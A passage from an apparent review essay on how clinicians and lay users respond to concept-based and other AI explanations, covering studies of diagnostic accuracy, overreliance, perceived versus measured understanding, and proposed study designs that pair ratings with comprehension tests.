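This display is based on named structures, but the examiner sees a shape and a number, not a list of what the system did or didn't find. Results with this display are therefore only indirect evidence about concept explanations.

The 27 examiners rated 40 videos unaided, then rated them again with the chart and the score. The table gives the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that an examiner rates a random abnormal video as more suspicious than a random normal one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

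| Group | Examiners | Unaided | With chart and score | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 8 | 0.966 | 0.975 | 0.009 |
| Fellows | 10 | 0.829 | 0.890 | 0.061 |
| Residents | 9 | 0.616 | 0.748 | 0.132 |

Residents gained about fifteen times as much as experts, who had almost no room to improve. As a share of the distance to a perfect score, the gains were much closer, at 34% for residents, 36% for fellows and 26% for experts.

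The system alone scored 0.861. Residents using it still scored well below that and would have done better by copying its score. On these averages, fellows using the system did better than either the fellows or the system alone. Sakai and colleagues conclude that examiners need experience to make use of the explanation. Another possible factor is that the examiners were not told how accurate the system was, so residents had no particular reason to prefer its score to their own judgement.

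No group saw the score without the chart, so the study cannot show how much the chart contributed. A resident could have improved by looking only at the score. Practice is a bigger worry here than in the melanoma studies, because the whole test took 20 to 40 minutes and the second round apparently followed the first without a break. Beginners also tend to learn more from a second look than experts do, so practice could explain some of the difference between the groups.

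The melanoma studies address the question better because they compare the explanation with the AI's diagnosis alone. In 2024, Chanda and colleagues found that clinicians with more experience of dermoscopy (examining skin under magnification) gained slightly more from the explanation (correlation 0.2, 95% interval 0.02 to 0.37). Those who rarely used dermoscopy were the most accurate with the diagnosis alone, and their accuracy dropped the most once they saw explanations. Some of that drop may be chance, since a group that happens to score highest in one round tends to score lower in the next.

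In the 2025 study, the correlation between experience and gain was −0.08 (p = .55) among the 61 dermatologists analyzed. The first study measured experience by how regularly people used dermoscopy and whether they took part in research on it, and the second by how many years they had worked as dermatologists. A doctor can work for twenty years without using dermoscopy much, so both results could be right. With 61 people, the second study could also have been too small to detect a correlation as weak as the first one.

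Less experienced clinicians probably gain more from AI support overall, because they have more errors for it to correct, but there is no good evidence that they gain more from concept explanations. If anything, the 2024 result suggests the opposite, perhaps because clinicians need to know what a "polymorphous vessel" looks like before its name can help them.

### Clinicians who do worse with explanations

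Average results can hide clinicians who do worse with an explanation. *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence* (Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues, 2025) examined this more closely than most studies. Nine sonographers and one obstetric registrar estimated fetal age from 65 ultrasound images of the head, first unaided, then with the model's estimate, and then with both the estimate and an explanation. The stages were at least 24 hours apart.

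The explanations were prototypes. The model matches parts of the new image to parts of images from its training data, and the user sees the matching regions side by side with the age range they suggest. No one names what the regions have in common. Nicolson and colleagues distinguish the method from concept-based explanation, but the study is useful here for what it shows about clinicians.

The average error fell from 23.5 days unaided to 15.7 with the model's estimate (p = .008). Adding the explanation lowered it to 14.3, which was not a significant change. The model alone was off by 9.4 days. With the explanation added, six participants improved, by up to 7.1 days, and four got worse, by up to 4.6. One participant's agreement with the model rose from 49% to 98%, while another's fell from 97% to 69%. The latter wrote that the explanations "made me lose interest in what the algorithm thought"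 and stopped looking at its predictions.

People who rated the explanations as helpful tended to have improved (r = −0.74 between the rating and the change in error). Age, years of experience and attitudes to AI did not predict who improved, but with ten people only a very strong relationship would have been detectable.

Chance may partly explain why some clinicians benefited from explanations and others didn't. Individual results would vary between two rounds even if the display stayed the same, and someone who did unusually badly in the second stage would be likely to improve in the third. The standard deviation across participants fell from 6.6 days to 4.2, as one would expect if chance were part of the reason. A fourth stage that repeated the third would have shown whether the same people benefited again, as they should if explanations suit some clinicians and not others.

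The task was also unfamiliar. Sonographers normally work out fetal age by measuring the head and consulting a growth chart, and none of them had been trained to judge it by eye. Concept explanations might produce less varied reactions than prototypes did, because they can use terms that clinicians may already use at work, such as "grey patterns" in dermatology.

### Corrections in the clinic

None of the experiments on melanoma, fetal hearts or fetal age let clinicians change the model's reasoning. The twelve-person skin study did, but it used photographs on a screen rather than patients.

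The ultrasound model is a more natural candidate because a clinician can correct it at two points, by redrawing an outline or by changing a property such as the angle, and the model recomputes everything that follows. Lin and colleagues designed it to allow such corrections. *Testing of Deep Learning Model in Real World Clinical Setting* (2024) describes a pilot in which clinicians used a model of this type in a working clinic, as preparation for later randomised trials. The pilot tested whether the model's explanations made it a more useful aid, not whether clinicians' corrections improved its final output.

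Results from on-screen studies may not carry over to clinical practice. Ud Din and colleagues report that 45 emergency physicians did not change their diagnoses when they received an accurate AI's predictions with heatmaps during their normal work. Doctors with patients waiting also have less time to adjust 22 sliders than participants in an on-screen study.

In ultrasound, a sonographer may not need to edit the model's concepts. If the model reports that the angle is wrong while the patient is still on the couch, she can move the probe and take a better picture. A study that counted only edits would record that she had ignored the feature, even though she had acted on the concept.

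## Perceived understanding compared with measured performance

Many of the clinicians in these studies filled in questionnaires as well as reading images, and in some studies the questionnaire responses were the only outcome. Questionnaires and interviews record what people say about a system, and someone who says she understands a model could mean several things.

The invented sparrow model gives the label B when its striped-chest reading is 0.1. A user who sees that reading next to "white throat: present" can honestly agree that she understood the explanation, because she knows what throats and chests are. She may still not know how the model combines these features, or whether the label would change if the chest reading rose to 0.2. It wouldn't, since the score would still be −0.1. She might also give a high rating because the display looks professional, or because she hasn't yet had to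 use the explanation.

### The illusion of explanatory depth

Psychologists documented a version of this problem long before anyone tested it on AI. In *The Misunderstood Limits of Folk Science* (2002), Rozenblit and Keil asked people to rate how well they understood everyday devices such as zips and flush toilets. After writing out, step by step, how a device works, participants rated their understanding lower. Rozenblit and Keil called the initial overestimate the illusion of explanatory depth. The illusion was much weaker for facts, procedures and stories, and most robust for devices with visible mechanisms. People seem to mistake knowing what a device does for knowing how it works.

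A concept display also shows some of the model's working parts, so it could plausibly produce the same illusion. The closest test, *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!* (Chromik, Eiband and colleagues, 2021), used a different kind of explanation. It studied 40 people in moderated sessions and 107 online workers, none of them technical users. The explanations came from SHAP, which divides a prediction into a positive or negative contribution from each input, and appeared in a spreadsheet-like layout. Participants used explanations of individual predictions to work out how the model behaved in general. Their perceived understanding fell when the researchers examined it.

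People rated their understanding lower after they tried to use the knowledge. The drop doesn't measure how much they had understood, because a hard test can also lower the confidence of someone who understood well.

In *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, Xuan, Small and colleagues measured confidence and correctness together. They showed 200 online participants four kinds of explanation for a simple model. For each kind, participants judged one statement about information the explanation conveys and one about information it doesn't, and said how confident they were. For example, a counterfactual explanation doesn't show which inputs matter most, but a reader may think it does.

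Lists of feature importance and charts showing which inputs lead to which output were the explanations people understood best, but also the ones they most often over-interpreted. People who were right about what an explanation communicated were more confident than those who were wrong. The pattern reversed for information the explanation left out, where people who misread it were more confident than those who recognised its limits.

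Xuan and colleagues did not test concept explanations, but their result is a reason to worry about them too, because a list of concept weights looks much like a list of feature importances. A user might correctly read that "striped chest" counted heavily towards a label and then assume that nothing outside the list affected it. That assumption is false for a hybrid model, which also uses information beyond its named concepts. A general rating of the list's clarity would not reveal the mistake, and users who made it might even rate the list as clearer.

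### Ingredient lists and example photographs

In *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI*, Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) compared ratings with two kinds of performance. Participants saw photographs of 24 plates of food, each with a question such as whether fat made up at least 30% of the nutrients. A simulated AI answered the question correctly for 75% of the plates.

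The study used two types of explanation. One listed the main ingredients the AI had recognised, such as nuts and cream cheese. The researchers call this deductive, but it is in effect a concept explanation without weights. The other, which they call inductive, showed four photographs of plates that the AI classed as similar. Everyone who received explanations saw ingredient lists for half of the plates and example photographs for the other half, in random order.

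In the first experiment, 183 people on Mechanical Turk predicted the AI's answer, as in the forward-simulation studies of concept explanations. The screen showed the plate's true fat content, so they did not need to know about nutrition. Buçinca and colleagues call this a proxy task because it stands in for the decision the AI is supposed to support.

In the second experiment, 102 other people made that decision themselves. Of these, 18 worked unaided, 19 saw the AI's answer alone and 65 saw its answer with both types of explanation.

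| | Ingredient lists | Example photographs |
|---|---|---|
| **Predicting the AI's answer** | | |
| Accuracy | 64% | 64% |
| Trust in the AI (1 to 5) | 3.40 | 3.55 |
| Share of people who preferred this type | 38% | 62% |
| **Deciding about the food** | | |
| Trust in the AI (1 to 5) | 3.68 | 3.44 |
| Share of people who preferred this type | 63% | 37% |
| Accuracy when the AI was right | 81% | 78% |
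| Accuracy when the AI was wrong | 48% | 63% |

People who predicted the AI's answers trusted and preferred the version with example photographs, while people who made the decisions trusted and preferred the version with ingredient lists. The first group's preference is a particular problem for questionnaires, because the researchers had asked which AI they would rather use if they had to judge the fat content themselves. Most chose the examples, but most of the people who actually judged the fat content chose the lists.

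The ratings also did not reveal overreliance. When the AI was wrong, people were right 15 percentage points less often with the lists they preferred than with the examples (p = .01). The prediction task would not have revealed this either, since accuracy on it was the same with both explanations. Equal scores in the forward-simulation studies of concept explanations likewise don't rule out a difference in decisions.

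The explanation participants preferred was not clearly worse, however, because overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the two. The table's figures give about 73% with lists and 74% with examples, and always following the AI would have given 75%. When the AI was right, participants did slightly but not significantly better with lists. If their accuracy when the AI was right and when it was wrong stayed the same with a more accurate AI, lists would give higher overall accuracy once the AI was right more than about 83% of the time. Whether the preference was a mistake therefore depends on how often the AI errs and how serious its errors are.

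Explanations raised accuracy from 68% with the AI's answer alone to 74% (p = .02). This result is less reliable than the comparison between lists and examples, the two types of explanation. The reported degrees of freedom show that the analysis treated about 2,000 answers as independent, although they came from 84 people, only 19 of whom had no explanation. The comparison between lists and examples used each of the 65 people who saw explanations as their own control. The researchers report that they repeated both experiments with the same main results.

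Participants also rated the statement "I understand how the AI made this recommendation." The average was 3.84 out of 5 with explanations and 3.67 without, both well above neutral. The Blackjack players who had seen only a suggested move were similarly satisfied with the explanations, although they had received none. Since people give high ratings even without an explanation, a score of 3.84 alone is weak evidence that the explanations helped participants understand the AI.

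### How the task changes the rating

Buçinca and colleagues attribute the reversal to mental effort. People predicting the AI's answer had to study the explanation, and they preferred the photographs because the ingredient lists were more demanding, requiring them to think about how fatty each ingredient was. People deciding about the food could skip the explanation and accept the AI's answer. The researchers suspect that many did this with the lists, and that the lists made the AI seem competent to people who had not examined them closely.

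This fits the results, but neither experiment measured how long people spent on an explanation or whether they skipped it. The experiments also used slightly different wording in their displays, and only the people making decisions saw the AI's answer, since the others had to predict it.

Eleven people, mostly graduate students, did the decision task in person while thinking aloud. Their ratings resembled those from the prediction task. Eight preferred the photographs, and ten found them easier to understand. The researchers suspect that talking about the explanations made people pay more attention to them. If so, asking people to think aloud, a common way to learn what users think of a system, also changes how they use it. But the group was very small, and graduate students who volunteer for a laboratory study may differ from online workers in other ways.

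One of the 11 said that with the lists "you can see what it's detecting but not why". This accurately describes a concept display without weights, which names the concepts but doesn't show how they lead to the label. The same person still found the lists more trustworthy. Several participants said that errors were easier to spot with the photographs, but people in this group agreed with wrong answers more often when they had photographs.

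### What clinicians report and what studies test

The 2026 review of medical imaging by Ud Din and colleagues covers 51 studies in which health professionals evaluated explanations. The table counts only studies that used a dedicated measure for the outcome.

| Outcome | Studies | Positive | Mixed | No effect | Negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding | 33 | 25 | 6 | 0 | 2 |
| Trust or confidence | 33 | 24 | 7 | 1 | 1 |
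| Diagnostic decisions | 34 | 23 | 6 | 4 | 1 |
| Usefulness in practice | 22 | 20 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Safety | 6 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

Explanations look best on usefulness, which studies mostly measured by asking clinicians, and worst on safety, which they measured by checking what people did when the AI was wrong. But six safety studies are too few to establish how often explanations improve safety, and they tested different kinds of explanation from most of the other studies. The two safety studies with positive results both tested explanations designed to counter overreliance on the AI. One presented evidence for and against a diagnosis, and the other showed similar past cases.

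In one of the negative studies, ten clinicians followed the AI 86% of the time, although its answers included deliberate errors. In the other, 28 clinicians became less accurate as the explanations grew more detailed. They also found the detailed versions harder to understand, so their ratings matched their performance. The study with mixed results used the explanations most similar to concept-based ones. Six clinicians saw scores for individual attributes along with prototypes, and these raised their confidence in the AI's wrong predictions as well as its correct ones.

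The counts combine all types of explanation. Thirty-seven of the 51 studies used heatmaps or other displays of influential inputs, and only six used concepts. The review's table of methods lists five studies that used TCAV, a technique related to TCAV, or a concept bottleneck, and none of them examined safety. The review therefore cannot show that concept explanations are unsafe, or that they are safer than heatmaps.

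Most of the samples were also small, with a median of ten clinicians. The reviewers judged about 60% of the studies to have a high risk of bias. The largest sample, of 118 people, consisted of non-experts, though the review counts them among its 861 clinicians. Counting positive studies gives a study of five people the same weight as one of 97.

Even the "understanding" row doesn't separate perceived from measured understanding. Its 25 positive results include both high clarity ratings from clinicians and good performance on structured comprehension tasks, because the reviewers put both measures in the same category.

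Ud Din and colleagues nonetheless conclude that concept-based and example-based explanations affect clinical decisions more robustly than heatmaps do. Much of the evidence for concepts comes from prostate MRI. Seven radiologists scored lesions better with interactive concept explanations, while ten radiologists in a separate study found lesions no more accurately with heatmap-style explanations. The contrast is encouraging, but the two studies had different designs and very few participants.

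The review cites *Translating the machine* (Wysocki, Mak and colleagues, 2025) as direct evidence that clinicians overestimate their understanding. According to the review, 27 ophthalmologists assessed six types of AI output for eye scans, and their comprehension varied between the types and often fell short of what they believed. The participants were actually ten ophthalmic specialists, ten ophthalmic practitioners and seven oncologists. An investigator interviewed them about realistic cases and collected ratings of their understanding, trust and readiness to use AI. The study's abstract gives no test scores, so the reported gap between belief and comprehension rests on the review's description.

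Wysocki and colleagues report that explanations increased trust when the AI's output matched expert opinion. In complex cases where the AI was wrong, experienced clinicians' trust fell, as it should have, while less experienced clinicians had mixed reactions. Comparing trust ratings across these cases is more useful than reporting a single average, because researchers can check whether trust moved in the right direction. In the 2024 melanoma study, by contrast, dermatologists trusted the model about equally whether its prediction was certain or uncertain.

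### What people want from explanations

Only users can tell researchers some things, such as what they want an explanation for. Kim, Watkins and colleagues (2023), in *"Help Me Help the AI"*, interviewed 20 users of Merlin, a bird identification app. The participants ranged from beginners to experienced birders, and from people who knew little about AI to people who worked with it. They looked at mock-ups of four types of explanation the app might offer: heatmaps, similar photographs, concepts and prototypes.

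Participants preferred the concepts and prototypes because these explanations refer to parts of a bird, as people do when they explain an identification to each other. They cared less about technical details than about information that would help them work with the app. They wanted to know when to trust it, become better birders, take photographs it could identify more easily, and give its developers useful feedback.

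Few of the experiments on concept explanations measured anything like these goals. Participants in the sparrow experiment could not take another photograph, and nobody tested whether they were better at identifying sparrows afterwards. A birder who learns from the app to look for a striped chest has benefited even if the explanation never changed her mind about a label, but an accuracy score for ten fixed photographs would not measure that benefit.

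The interviews can't show that concept explanations would achieve any of this, though. Users who react to a mock-up never have to discover that a concept reading is wrong. The experiments on food also show that preferences can easily reverse once people have real decisions to make.

Interviews in medicine have produced more specific requests. In *Stakeholder Criteria for Trust in Artificial Intelligence–Based Computer Perception Tools*, clinicians wanted to see which variables had contributed to an output. One asked why a cutoff was 15 and not 20. A concept display might list the right variables without answering that question, which is about the rule that turns them into a conclusion. Patients wanted access to the raw data as well as clear summaries, even if they might not follow every technical detail, a preference that a comprehension test alone would not have revealed.

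Low ratings and puzzled comments are also useful for finding faults in a display. A third of the dermatology clinicians questioned the meaning or usefulness of the model's concepts, which the developers could not have learned from an accuracy score. Doctors who dislike a tool may stop using it, and then its accuracy in a laboratory hardly matters. Ratings can even track performance, as they did in Nicolson and colleagues' small study of fetal age, although those participants rated the explanations after using them to make real estimates.

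### Pairing a rating with a test

A high rating is good evidence that people found a display acceptable, but it cannot show that they could predict the model's output, would notice its errors or would make better decisions. Higher ratings from one group also cannot show that it understood more than another, because dermatologists and students, for example, may hold themselves to different standards when they tick "agree".

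*Explainable neuro-symbolic artificial intelligence for automated interpretation of corneal topography* reports that patients who read language-model summaries of their eye scans rated their comprehension and trust at 4.6 out of 5 on average. The paper takes these ratings as a sign that the summaries conveyed the diagnosis effectively, but a patient who had misunderstood her diagnosis without realising it could have given the same rating. A short test asking patients to state their diagnosis and what they should do next would have shown whether they understood.

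For a concept explanation, the test should cover the same knowledge that participants rate. The usual agree-or-disagree scale makes the two scores hard to compare, because nobody can say whether 4 out of 5 is too high for a person who scores 70% on a test. It is better to ask participants to predict their test score. After working with the model for a while, they could estimate how many of its next ten labels they would predict correctly, then predict those labels with the concept readings on the screen. The difference between the estimated and actual scores measures overconfidence directly.

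Suppose that one group has seen only the model's labels and another has also seen its concepts:

| Group | Estimated score | Actual score | Overestimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 6.0 | 6.0 | 0 |
| Labels and concepts | 8.0 | 6.5 | 1.5 |

From a questionnaire alone, researchers would conclude that the concepts improved understanding by two points out of ten, but the test shows a gain of only half a point. Without the estimates, they would see this small benefit but miss that the concepts had made people overconfident.

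Researchers could add questions that people cannot answer from the display, as Xuan and colleagues did, and include "this explanation doesn't tell me" among the possible answers. For the sparrow model, they might ask whether the bird's surroundings could have influenced the chest reading. They could also report people's confidence separately for the model's correct and incorrect labels, to see whether an explanation helped people tell the two apart.

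Participants should make their decisions before answering questions about their understanding, because being asked to talk or think about an explanation may change how closely they study it. They can then estimate their scores, take the test and rate their understanding again. A randomly chosen half could give the second rating before the test instead. If ratings fell only among people who had already taken the test, the researchers could attribute the fall to the test rather than to boredom or second thoughts.
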